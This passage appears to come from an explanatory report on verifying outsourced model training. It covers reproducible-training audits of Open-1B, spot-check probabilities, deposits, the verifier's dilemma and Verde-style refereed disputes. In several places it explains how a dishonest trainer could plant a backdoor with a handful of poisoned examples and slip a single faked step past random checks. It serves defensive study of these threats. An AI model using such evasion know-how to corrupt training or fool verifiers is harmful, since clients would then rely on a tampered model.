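4. It adds the two averages and halves the result.

The full calculation is

g = ((g₀ + g₁) × ½ + (g₂ + g₃) × ½) × ½

The optimizer then uses g to update the weights.

The grouping matters because rounding depends on which numbers are added first. Suppose the machines keep only three significant digits, and the gradients for one weight are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The first node's sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100, so its average is 50. The second node's average is 0.4. Adding them gives 50.4, and the final gradient is 25.2. A program that added the four numbers one after another would lose all three small ones to rounding and get 25.0.

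Four GPUs in a single node would add their gradients in exactly that way. The text in each step therefore doesn't depend on cluster size, but the last digits of the weights do. The audit program takes the number of nodes and the number of GPUs per node as inputs. If a trainer changes the size of its cluster partway through a run, the auditor has to know which steps used which layout.

Averages can also differ because of rounding. An ordinary processor divides by six and rounds once, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. With three significant digits, 4.20 / 6 is 0.700, but 4.20 × 0.167 is 0.701. Open-1B multiplies by the rounded value both on the cluster and in the audit.

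Memory is another constraint on a single machine. At four bytes per number, one full gradient for Open-1B takes about 6.4 gigabytes. The audit program adds a node's result to its partner's as soon as both are ready, so with eight nodes it holds at most four full gradients instead of eight. It can also move idle gradients to disk.

Open-1B splits only the data and the storage among its GPUs. Training runs for larger models often split individual matrix multiplications too. This method, called tensor parallelism, requires further sums between GPUs inside every layer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to keep the order of these sums the same for any number of GPUs. The technique was developed for running models and for reinforcement learning. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) is also about getting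 identical results across parallel layouts in reinforcement learning. An auditable run of a much larger model would probably need a similar method.

### What the run cost

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run took 27.8 days of computing, spread over 29.5 days because of failures and engineering problems. It ran at about 5 percent of the GPUs' peak speed.

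They also implemented the same model in ordinary PyTorch, with compiled code and BF16 arithmetic, and compared the throughput. The table gives tokens per second, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Nodes | PyTorch | RepOps, 8-bit integers | Slowdown | RepOps with hashing | Slowdown with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times | 40,000 | 7.2 times |
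| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times | 74,900 | 7.1 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times | 132,700 | 7.0 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training takes about five times as long as training in PyTorch, but that figure leaves out the time spent on hashing, and an auditor needs the hashes to check most steps. Training on the 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days on six nodes at PyTorch's speed.

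The gap narrows on more nodes mainly because PyTorch loses speed. Its steps are so short that network communication takes up a large part of each one, and this cluster's network was slow. On a faster network, the gap at six nodes would probably stay closer to the single-node figure.

These slowdowns are far larger than those of the 2025 version of RepOps, but the earlier benchmarks restricted PyTorch to FP32. The newer benchmarks let PyTorch use BF16 on tensor cores, so they are a better guide to how much speed a trainer would lose.

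Most of the extra time goes to the arithmetic. A typical step in the main part of the run took 28 seconds. Hashing the state took about 6 seconds, and adding the gradients between nodes took another 2.6. That leaves about 19 seconds for the arithmetic, whereas PyTorch would finish the entire step in just over 4.

Hashing takes about 6 seconds however many nodes there are, because each GPU hashes the same amount of data. Over the whole run this adds up to more than five days. Gensyn's program copies the data from the GPU to the CPU before hashing it, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all the delay by hashing on the GPU. Adding in a fixed order between nodes takes less extra time when the number of nodes is a power of two. For the same 804 megabytes, it took 1.13 times as long as NCCL on two nodes and 1.59 times as long on four, but 3.54 times as long on six, where the blocks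 are uneven.

Using the same type of GPU on both sides would avoid much of the slowdown, though the trainer and verifier would still need the common data stream and the fixed order of communication. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, and the deterministic mode for attention layers lowers throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Yang and colleagues cite a rewrite of matrix multiplication that lowers its speed by about 20 percent, and report that the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. Gensyn accepts a much larger slowdown because it wants a volunteer with a laptop to get the same bits as an H100.

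RepOps is even slower in BF16, so Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit integers in most of the model's layers. In an early version, the first layers became unstable after about 2,000 training steps because the spacing between the 8-bit values drifted. The usual fix is to round up or down at random, but that would have required another reproducible source of random numbers. They instead recalculated the spacing from the weights at every step, which took about 2 percent more time.

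After 400 billion tokens, the losses of the 8-bit model and the BF16 version differed by about 0.2, and Open-1B's loss was about 2.6. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the lower score to training on only a tenth as much text, since training was too slow for them to use more.

### How long a replay takes

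Donaghy and colleagues give no timings for the audit program, but their training speeds allow an estimate. A node with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, or about 5,260 per GPU. By this calculation, one H100 needs

4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds

or about 15 minutes to replay a step from the main part of the run. Steps in the last tenth of the run have twice as many tokens and would take half an hour. The whole run would take about 880 days, or 2.4 years. A slower GPU or a laptop would need longer, which is why Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to share the steps.

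To replay a step, an auditor needs the exact weights and optimizer state from just before it. Gensyn publishes these only every 100 steps, and Donaghy and colleagues do not explain how an auditor gets the state for a step in between. The obvious way is to replay forward from the last checkpoint. Checking the hundredth step after a checkpoint would then take 25 hours on an H100, and checking an average step would take about 12.6 hours. This also checks every step in between, so it is more natural to audit a whole segment of 100 steps than a single step.

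Gensyn could also send auditors the missing states on request. The auditors could check each state against the hash for that step, so they wouldn't have to take it on trust. Each state takes up about 16 gigabytes, with the weights in BF16 and Adam's two values per weight in FP32. Saving the state at all 80,957 steps would take 1.3 petabytes, compared with 13 terabytes for the checkpoints every 100 steps.

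The auditor can check the segments in any order, because each starts from a published checkpoint. The first segment starts from random weights, which the auditor can regenerate from the seed and compare exactly with the published ones. This replaces the statistical test that proof-of-learning uses for the starting weights.

### What a full audit would show

If auditors replayed every step and every hash matched, they would know that the published data and code produced the published weights. An undeclared example would change the gradient and therefore the hash, unless it changed none of the numbers in the training state, in which case it would not have affected the model. Spot checks and tolerances can't give this assurance. It matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a handful of examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

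The proof that Gensyn trained the model as declared comes from replaying the steps that led to the final hash. The hash is only a commitment, although they also say that it proves this by itself.

Repeating a run without matching it bit for bit establishes much less. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining another open model, Olmo 3 7B, from scratch on Google's own chips. The retrained model matched the original on held-out tests, so the published recipe evidently works. But the match doesn't rule out a few hidden examples in the original training data, because they might not have affected those tests.

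Even a complete audit of Open-1B would not show that the declared data is harmless. The dataset contains 332 million documents, and a biased or poisoned one would pass every check because the auditor would train on it too. Auditors could look for documents that Gensyn added by comparing the dataset with the four public collections it comes from. Finding poison already in those collections is a separate and harder problem. The audit also would not show how many other runs Gensyn tried before choosing this one to publish.

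The audit also depends on the RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If hidden code in the library altered the gradients, it would alter them in both the original run and the replay, and the hashes would still match. An independent version of the library would guard against this, but its developers would have to reproduce RepOps's rounding exactly.

Updates to the library can also make earlier results fail verification. Gensyn's documentation for REE, a tool that uses RepOps to run finished models, warns that version 0.6.0 changed the last bits of one common operation. Some results from version 0.5.0 now fail the current version's check, so users have to verify them with 0.5.0. Anyone who audits Open-1B years from now will need software that still produces the original bits.

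*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), which describes a tool for debugging large training runs, notes that software bugs and hardware glitches can silently corrupt a run and be discovered only much later. An auditor who finds a mismatch would at least learn which step went wrong, and could ask others to replay it before accusing anyone.

By early December 2026, no audit results for Open-1B had appeared in the news. Gensyn's home page listed none among its latest news and research in mid-November, though volunteers may have recorded some in the audit app. The evidence Donaghy and colleagues report comes from their own cluster. Interruptions divided the run into seven parts. After each interruption, they restarted from a checkpoint and used the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that the restart was correct.

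## Deciding how much of the work to repeat

Replaying all of Open-1B would take one H100 about 2.4 years, and few clients will pay for that much checking. A client can hire several trainers for the same job and compare their results, or have a verifier repeat a random part of the work. How much to repeat depends on how much of the work a dishonest trainer has to fake and how much it would gain by cheating.

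### Hiring several trainers for the same job

The simplest check is to give the whole job to two trainers and compare the hashes of their final weights. This doubles the computation. If the hashes differ, the client knows that at least one result is wrong, but not which. A third trainer allows a majority vote, which gives the right answer if at least two of the three are honest. Outvoting s dishonest trainers takes 2s + 1 trainers in total, so outvoting two takes five. Arun and colleagues point out that a client who can find out which of two trainers made the error needs only one honest trainer.

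Full duplication halves the useful work in a shared run. *SENTINEL* (2026), which describes a method for checking contributors who each train some of a model's layers, gives the example of 320 workers, where 160 train and the other 160 repeat what the first 160 did.

Adding a third trainer can make a false result more likely to get through. Suppose one provider in five is dishonest, the dishonest ones collude, and the client picks providers at random. Two providers agree on a false result with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. With three providers and a majority vote, the false result wins whenever at least two are dishonest:

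3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 percent

The client accepts more false results because it no longer requires all providers to agree. But it gets an answer more often, since requiring two providers to agree would leave 32 percent of jobs without one. With five providers, the client accepts the false result 5.8 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the providers are independent. Three companies may rent machines in the same data centre, where one intruder or one faulty software update can change all three results in the same way. One company may also trade under three names, in which case the hashes match but the client has paid three times for one result.

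A provider can also copy another's answer. To prevent this, each provider should first send a hash of its result, its name and a secret random number together. Nobody reveals a result until all the hashes are in.

### Voting on every gradient

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies duplication to each training step. A central server divides the batch among many workers and must recover the exact sum of the gradients, whatever the dishonest workers send. The paper proves that tolerating s dishonest workers requires at least 2s + 1 copies of each gradient. With only 2s copies, half could show one value and half another, and the server couldn't determine which half was honest. With 2s + 1 copies, the server can recover the sum even if the dishonest workers collude, know the defence and have unlimited computing power.

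With 15 workers and s = 1, the server can form five groups of three. Every worker in a group computes the same three gradients and sends their sum. The server takes the majority answer from each group and adds the five answers. Each worker does three times as much computing as it would without the defence, but still sends only one vector. The scheme guarantees protection against only one dishonest worker, because two in the same group would outvote the third. It can survive as many as five if each is in a different group.

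The server ends up with the same model as if nobody had cheated, so a poisoned gradient can't affect it even once. But the amount of repeated work rises quickly with the number of dishonest workers. Tolerating 7 dishonest workers among 16 takes 15 copies of the work, so almost every worker computes the whole batch. The vote also requires honest workers to send identical numbers.

### What random checks find

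A verifier can save most of this work by repeating only some segments of one trainer's run. Suppose the record has N segments, m of them false, and the verifier picks n at random. The first pick misses the false ones with probability (N − m) / N, the next with probability (N − m − 1) / (N − 1), and so on. Each of these factors is at most 1 − m/N, so

chance of finding a false segment ≥ 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

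The 78,000-step ResNet-20 run described earlier has 780 segments of 100 steps. If the trainer faked 5 percent of them, a 95 percent chance of finding one requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 segments. If the trainer faked only one segment, checking 59 finds it with probability 59/780, or 7.6 percent.

The formula slightly overestimates the work because the verifier never picks the same segment twice. The table gives the exact numbers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment.

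| False segments out of 780 | Segments to check | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 78 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 39 | 57 | 7.3% |
| 8 | 243 | 31% |
| 1 | 741 | 95% |

The number of checks needed to catch a trainer that fakes a fixed share of the run hardly depends on the run's length. If 5 percent is faked, 59 checks are still enough for a run ten times as long. But those checks would find a single false segment less than 1 percent of the time. Spot checks therefore work against lazy trainers, but not against a malicious one that needs to fake only a single step.

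Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks. Their forger skipped the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of the training and submitted an old checkpoint for every missing step. They made ten checks per run. When the forger skipped 10 percent, the formula predicted that at most 35 percent of the forgeries would pass, and 31 to 49 percent did. When it skipped 30 percent, the predicted maximum was 3 percent, and 2 to 4 percent passed. When it skipped half, the predicted maximum was 0.1 percent, and none passed.

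The highest of these rates was mostly due to chance. On that network, 22 of 45 forgeries passed, and in 21 of them the verifier had not drawn a false segment. In the other, it drew the segment in which training had stopped. The trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the resulting error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for forgeries in the gradient statistics that trainers reported. This method needs no checkpoints from the trainer, but the verifier must first do a full training run of its own for comparison. The forger copied the statistics from its own honest steps, and the detectors rated a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

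The trainer must commit to the whole run before it learns which segments the verifier will check. If the verifier announces ten draws as the run proceeds, a trainer that has seen the tenth can fake everything after it without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the trainer learns nothing about later checks from earlier ones. The verifier must also compare hashes to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends in the delivered model. Otherwise the trainer could record one run honestly and deliver the model from another.

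A client worried about poisoned data can instead check a small part of every step. Jin and colleagues divide the computation into blocks and recommend verifying the input block of each step. This should reveal swapped examples at any step, though it would probably miss a trainer that directly edits weights deeper in the model. The client still has to recompute some of the committed values, because a trainer can commit to invented ones. Jin and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the existence of commitments proves that training occurred.

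### Making cheating unprofitable

A lazy trainer cheats to save money, so the verifier only has to make cheating a losing bet. Suppose the trainer puts down a deposit D and receives R for the job. Cheating saves it a cost c, and the verifier catches it with probability p. If that happens, it loses both the payment and the deposit. Compared with honest work, cheating changes its expected profit by

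c − p × (R + D)

The trainer therefore loses money by cheating if

p > c / (R + D)

Suppose the computing for a job costs 80, the job pays 100, and the trainer can skip all of the computing. With a deposit of 700, the threshold is 80/800, or 10 percent. A deposit of 7,900 lowers it to 80/8,000, or 1 percent. Without a deposit, the verifier would have to catch more than 80 percent of cheats.

A trainer that skips only part of the job saves less but is harder to catch. If it skips 30 percent, it saves 24. A verifier that picks one job in ten and recomputes one random segment of it catches this trainer 3 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.03 × 800, also 24. The saving and the expected loss are both proportional to the share skipped, so checking slightly more than one job in ten makes the expected loss exceed the saving whatever that share is. With 780 segments per job, the verifier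 repeats only about 1/7,800 of the training.

The inequality ignores time. A trainer that skips work finishes early and can take another job. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain whose participants train models, compares profit per hour instead. It divides each job into stages, and verifiers recompute a few at random. If every check of a false stage succeeds, two checks per job make honest training the most profitable choice even without a penalty. If a check catches a false stage only half the time, the penalty must be at least

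1 / (2ᵃ − 1)

times the payment, where a is the number of stages checked. With five stages, that is about 3 percent. The evidence for the design is a proof and a simulation of 1,000 participants, in which nobody trained an actual model.

These calculations can fail for several reasons, one of which is that many trainers can't afford the deposit. A deposit of 7,900 is 79 times the payment for the job and would exclude most of the small providers and volunteers that an open network is meant to attract.

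Honest trainers can also lose their deposits because of hardware noise. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, spot checks rejected about 3 percent of the honest runs of one image classifier. If the verifier checks just often enough to deter cheating, p × (R + D) equals c, so a 3 percent false alarm rate costs an honest trainer an average of 0.03 × 80 = 2.4 per job. The trainer's profit of 20 per job covers that average loss, but a single false alarm wipes out the profit from 40 jobs with the smaller deposit, or 400 with the larger one. A verifier should therefore have someone else repeat a failed segment before it takes a deposit. Bitwise reproducible training removes this source of false alarms.

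The most serious problem is a gain from outside the system. Suppose a rival would pay a trainer 10,000 for a hidden backdoor. The trainer does all the work, so it saves nothing, but it collects the 10,000 if the verifier misses the false step. To deter it, the verifier needs

p > 10,000 / (R + D + 10,000)

With the deposit of 700, the verifier would have to repeat 92.6 percent of the segments, which means 723 of the 780. Even with the deposit of 7,900, it would have to repeat 434.

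Sometimes a cheat gains even if the verifier catches it. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a market for outsourced computing on the Ethereum blockchain. In one example, a computation decides who receives 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, but whoever takes the job has to deposit only 10. The party about to lose the money could take the job and submit a wrong answer to cause a delay. More frequent checks wouldn't prevent this.

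*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a network for checking models' answers, is too optimistic about deposits. In a formal dispute on the network, a random committee repeats the computation, and a two-thirds majority can take the operator's deposit. The paper argues that cheating loses money on average at any reasonable rate of challenges, because verification costs little compared with the possible gains from fraud. But larger gains make fraud more attractive, so the deposit has to grow with them.

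### The verifier's dilemma

Deposits deter cheating only if someone checks the work, and as Zhao and colleagues noted, a verifier has little reason to check once nobody cheats. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this problem, called the verifier's dilemma, for a split in the Bitcoin blockchain in July 2015.

Verifiers paid for each check can collect the money without doing the work. Paying them only for finding errors doesn't help if there are no errors to find, so TrueBit introduces some deliberately. For each job, the trainer prepares a right and a wrong answer, and random bits determine which one it must submit. About one job in a thousand gets a deliberate error, and a verifier who reports it wins a jackpot. A trainer told to submit the wrong answer still receives its normal payment.

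The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If checking a job costs 80, a lone verifier needs an average jackpot of at least 80,000 to break even. TrueBit pays out no more than a third of its fund at once, so the fund must hold at least 240,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would pay a tax of 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the job. For a job that costs 80, the tax would be 400 to 4,000, whereas hiring two more trainers and taking a vote would add about 160.

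Large jackpots also invite fraud. If the expected jackpot is 1,000 and the deposit is 10, a trainer can submit a wrong answer, report it from a second account and make 990. Deposits must therefore exceed the expected jackpot. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops the deliberate errors and jackpots. Its mechanism selects several trainers for each job and requires each to submit an answer, so none can simply approve another's work. If their answers differ, a dispute begins.

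*SEDULity* instead hides a signal in valid training, much like the harmless deviations in Zhao and colleagues' protocol. For each stage, the trainer secretly chooses a flag of 0, 1 or 2, which changes the order of the training data. The verifier first recomputes the stage with flag 0. If the result doesn't match, it tries 1 or 2, and it earns a bonus for reporting the right one. A verifier that doesn't recompute the stage can only guess the flag. No stage contains a deliberate error, so none of the training is wasted.

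The drawback is that a verifier may stop too soon. If flags 0 and 1 both fail, the verifier in *SEDULity* assumes the answer is 2 without testing it. A trainer that faked the stage and claimed flag 2 would then pass, so the verifier catches such a trainer only half the time.

### Contributors who check one another

Contributors to a shared run can take turns as verifiers. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for volunteers who all have the full dataset and don't trust any central server. Each step works like this:

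1. A public random seed tells each contributor which examples to use.
2. Contributors compute their gradients and broadcast the hashes.
3. They combine the gradients with a rule that limits how far any one of them can pull the result.
4. They jointly generate a random number, which none of them can predict or control. It selects one or more validators and a contributor for each to check.
5. While the others compute the next gradient, the validator recomputes the one it has to check and compares the hashes.

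If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient. They ban the contributor if the gradient was wrong, and the validator if the accusation was false. A contributor can also have another removed for breaking the protocol, for instance by refusing to send data, but it must leave as well. A dishonest minority can't use this rule to take over, since it loses one member for every honest contributor it removes.

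Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with 16 contributors, seven of them malicious. These seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step, for example by reversing their gradients or training on wrong labels. Dishonest validators never reported anyone. With strong limits on individual gradients, one validator per step was enough against every attack except one, in which the attackers coordinated small changes that looked like normal variation. Two validators per step, which used an eighth of the computing power, were enough against that one too. The protocol usually removed all seven attackers within 150 steps, and the model regained its earlier accuracy.

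A rough calculation shows why this takes so few checks. With one validator, the first draw pairs an honest validator with an attacker with probability

9/16 × 7/15 ≈ 26 percent

The probability falls as attackers leave, to 10 percent for the last one. On average, it takes about 37 steps to remove all seven.

Without attacks, the strong limits lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 percent on average. Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, again with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it would have by starting over.

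*DRACO* would need 15 copies of each gradient to withstand seven attackers. Gorbunov and colleagues' method needs far less computing because it lets some bad gradients through, limits the damage, and bans the senders later. This works well against contributors who attack repeatedly. If a contributor attacks only once, the chance that an honest validator checks that step is less than 4 percent. The limit on each gradient reduces the effect of a single attack, but the experiments measured accuracy and loss, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

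Gorbunov and colleagues let new contributors join midway, but count the newcomers' work only after they have computed correct gradients for many steps. Someone who creates a hundred false identities must do a hundred contributors' worth of computing. This requirement plays a similar role to a deposit, except that contributors put up computation instead of money.

### How many volunteers it takes to cover a run

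A shared run can spread its checks over thousands of steps, but a single backdoor may need only one of them. For a finished run such as Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors who together check every step. If the auditors choose at random, they will often pick steps that somebody else has already checked. After n audits of a run with N steps, the share that nobody has checked is about

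e^(−n/N)

Open-1B has 80,957 steps. After that many random audits, about 37 percent of the steps remain unchecked, and after three times as many, about 5 percent. The last few take the longest to find. Covering all of them takes, on average,

N × (ln N + 0.577) ≈ 962,000 audits

or nearly 12 per step.

It makes more sense for volunteers to check whole segments between published checkpoints. Open-1B has about 810 of these segments, and if volunteers choose them at random, covering them all takes about 5,900 audits. If each volunteer does one audit, that requires 5,900 people, each using an H100 for about a day or slower hardware for longer. On H100s, the audits would take about 17.5 years of computing time in total, compared with 2.4 years for checking each segment only once. A 95 percent chance of finding one particular false segment requires about 2,430 random audits.

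A public list of unchecked segments would reduce the number of audits to 810, but an ally of the trainer could then choose to audit the false segment and report that it matched. Assigning each segment to three randomly chosen volunteers takes 2,430 audits, but if a tenth of the volunteers are dishonest, all three will be dishonest for only about one segment in a thousand.

Volunteers can also report a match without running anything, because the correct hashes are already public. A reported match is therefore weak evidence unless the organisers know and trust the volunteer. A reported mismatch is easier to test, since anyone with the right software can replay the same segment.

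## Settling a disagreement with a weak referee

Checking a mismatch in Open-1B by replaying the segment takes about a day on an H100. If a client without that hardware gave the same job to two trainers, it can instead make them find the first step at which their runs differ, and then judge only that step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and, at greater length, in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

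### Where two runs part

If two trainers start from the same weights and follow the same instructions but end with different weights, there must be a step where they started in the same state and finished in different states. A correct step has only one result, so at least one trainer got that step wrong. A referee can find out who did by repeating the step.

In the one-weight model, a correct step on the two-example batch turns a weight w into 0.9w + 0.29. Two trainers report these weights:

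| After step | Trainer A | Trainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 2.171 | 2.171 |
| 3 | 2.2439 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.30951 | 2.36 |

Their results first differ at step 3. The referee computes 0.9 × 2.171 + 0.29 = 2.2439 and rejects B's result. B calculated step 4 correctly from a wrong weight, so a referee who tested only the last step would have found no error.

For a long run, the referee can use binary search. It asks both trainers for a hash of their state at the midpoint. If the hashes match, it continues with the second half, and otherwise with the first. Narrowing 8,000 steps to one takes 13 comparisons. A dishonest trainer gains nothing by lying about the midpoint, because the referee always keeps an interval whose start both trainers accept and whose end they dispute. If the dishonest trainer sends the honest hash, it still has to defend a false result, now starting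 from an honest state and with half as many steps.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed that this works for any efficiently computable function, provided nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Their prototype, Quin, settled disputes over Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

The client gets the right answer if at least one trainer is honest. With more than two trainers, the referee settles disputes between pairs until one result is left. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee accepts whichever false result is left. If they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it.

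This guarantee is much stronger than that of a majority vote. In the earlier example with one dishonest provider in five, a vote among three accepted a false result 10.4 percent of the time. A referee accepts one only if all three are dishonest, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. With two providers, a referee accepts no more false results than a client who requires both to agree, and it also settles the jobs on which they disagree.

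### Narrowing the dispute to one training step

In Verde, Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. The client specifies the model, the starting weights, the data and the optimizer. The referee, who may be the client, knows all of these but can't train the model. Honest parties must get bit-for-bit identical results, for example by using RepOps.

The trainers could hash their state after every step, but at 15 seconds per hash for Llama-8B, 8,000 steps would take 33 hours of hashing. Verde's first phase therefore starts with a few checkpoints and adds more only where the trainers disagree. Suppose they use 20 intervals per level, and one of them cheated in step 5,137:

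1. During training, each trainer saves a checkpoint every 400 steps. Their final hashes differ, so they send the referee all 20 hashes. The lists agree up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both re-run those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th. The lists now agree up to step 5,120 and differ at 5,140.
3. Both re-run those 20 steps and hash each one, which leads the referee to step 5,137.

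Each trainer re-runs 420 steps, or about 5.3 percent of the job. With N intervals per level, the share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

Using more intervals reduces re-running but increases storage. The table shows both amounts for 8,000 steps and a model with eight billion four-byte weights.

| Intervals per level | Levels | Steps each trainer re-runs | Storage, weights only | Storage with Adam state |
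|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | up to 8,000 (100%) | 64 GB | 192 GB |
| 20 | 3 | 420 (5.3%) | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 2 | 80 (1%) | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Arun and colleagues mention a few hundred gigabytes for 20 intervals and a few terabytes for 100, but they count only the weights. A re-run also needs the optimizer state, so the last column gives the realistic sizes.

In this phase, each trainer sends the referee only 60 hashes of 32 bytes, less than two kilobytes. Arun and colleagues dropped binary search because sending a whole list of fewer than 100 hashes is faster than many rounds of questions.

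### Narrowing it to one operation

The referee could now run the disputed step itself, but for Llama-8B it would first have to download 96 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state, and would need more memory than that to run the step. To avoid this, Verde's second phase narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

A training step is a graph of operations in which the results of some are the inputs of others. In the one-weight model, with input 3 and correct output 9, the step consists of four:

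1. output = 2 × 3 = 6
2. error = 6 − 9 = −3
3. gradient = 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18
4. new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

The graph for a real model covers the forward pass, the gradient computation and the optimizer. All parties list the operations in the same order, and each operation comes after the ones whose results it uses.

Each trainer re-runs the disputed step and writes a record for every operation. Each record contains the operation's type and settings, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Each trainer then hashes its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. The referee finds the first hash that differs between the two lists and asks both trainers for the full record behind it.

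This only works if the list describes the same computation that the trainer defended in the first phase. Otherwise a trainer could claim false weights in the first phase and send an honest list in the second. The two trainers' lists would then match, and the referee would have no operation to judge. Verde prevents this by making each checkpoint hash the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashed records of all operations in the latest step. The referee rebuilds the root from the list and rejects the list if the root differs from the trainer's earlier checkpoint hash.

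The records include hashes of the updated weights and optimizer state, so the root commits the trainer to those as well. But the trainer has to hash every intermediate result of the step. Arun and colleagues' 15 seconds cover only the weights and optimizer state, so a full Verde checkpoint should take longer.

### How the referee decides

The two records can differ in three ways:

- **The graph.** One trainer used a different operation, setting or connection, for example a learning rate of 0.1 in operation 4. The referee knows the client's specification and checks which record follows it. It doesn't have to calculate anything.
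- **An input.** If the trainers disagree about a weight at the start of the step, each must prove with a Merkle path that its value belongs to the checkpoint they both accepted. Only the honest one can. If the input came from an earlier operation, the referee looks up that operation's output. For example, a trainer can't use −4 as the error in operation 3, because both trainers have already agreed that operation 2 gave −3. The referee also knows the training data, so it can settle a dispute about a swapped example.
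- **An output.** Both trainers used the same operation and inputs but report different results, say gradients of −18 and −28. Only here does the referee have to run the operation. Either trainer can send it the inputs, because it can check them against the hashes both accepted.

Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Their example is the multiplication inside an attention layer, which they split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes each. Some operations are larger. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B multiplies by a matrix of about 525 million weights, or 2.1 gigabytes in FP32.

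A referee who can't handle a full matrix multiplication can narrow the dispute further, to a single number. If the two trainers' product matrices differ, they differ in at least one entry, and that entry depends on only one row of the first input matrix and one column of the second. If each holds 4,096 four-byte values, the referee needs only 32 kilobytes of data. The trainers would have to hash each row and column separately so that the referee could check the two it receives.

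### An auditor who repeats the training

Verde always requires at least two full training runs. In Srivastava and colleagues' protocol, which is based on TrueBit's verification game, one trainer does the job and an auditor repeats it only if the client becomes suspicious.

The trainer gives the auditor the settings, the random seed and its rounding logs. The auditor repeats the whole run, hashes the weights at the same intervals and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the root matches the trainer's, the audit ends. Otherwise the two compare the hashes one level down. They continue on the left if the left hashes differ, and on the right if they match. Because the left half covers the earlier checkpoints, this search always leads to the first checkpoint that differs.

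In an 8,000-step run with 64 checkpoints, six comparisons narrow the dispute to 125 steps. A judge, who can repeat up to about an epoch of training, then reruns those steps to decide who is right. The judge needs the actual weights from the last checkpoint both parties accept, but the tree contains only hashes, so one of the parties must have saved those weights or be able to recompute them.

The judge matters because the auditor may be wrong. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that in similar disputes, a blockchain can't tell a false result from a false alarm without a way to adjudicate the claim. If a client consults several auditors, one honest auditor is enough to expose any fraud that changed the weights.

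The choice between the two methods depends partly on how often a client asks for an audit. If a client audits one job in ten, each job takes as much computing on average as 1.3 to 1.6 ordinary runs, including the slowdown from rounding logs. Two runs of Llama-1B with RepOps on an A100 take 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary FP32 run. These figures come from different models and baselines, but auditing clearly takes less computing when audits are rare.

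The weakness is that someone has to become suspicious before an audit starts, and a client may never notice a hidden backdoor. Auditing jobs at random avoids the need for suspicion but still misses most one-off frauds. The auditor also needs access to the weights, so a company that sells fine-tuning of a secret model can limit audits to auditors it trusts with them.

### Silence, lost checkpoints and collusion

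A dishonest trainer may stop answering. Under Srivastava and colleagues' rule, a trainer who doesn't reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit. The deadline has to leave an honest trainer enough time to re-run its segment. If an 8,000-step job takes ten days, re-running 400 steps takes half a day, so a silent trainer can delay the audit by at least that long. With 100 intervals per level, the first re-run takes 2.4 hours.

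An honest trainer can also lose the dispute because it lost a checkpoint. If its checkpoint at step 4,800 is gone, it can start from step 4,400 and re-run 800 steps. If all its checkpoints are gone, it can repeat the job from the starting weights, but that takes ten days, so it will probably miss the deadline. Keeping a second copy of the checkpoints is therefore a sensible precaution.

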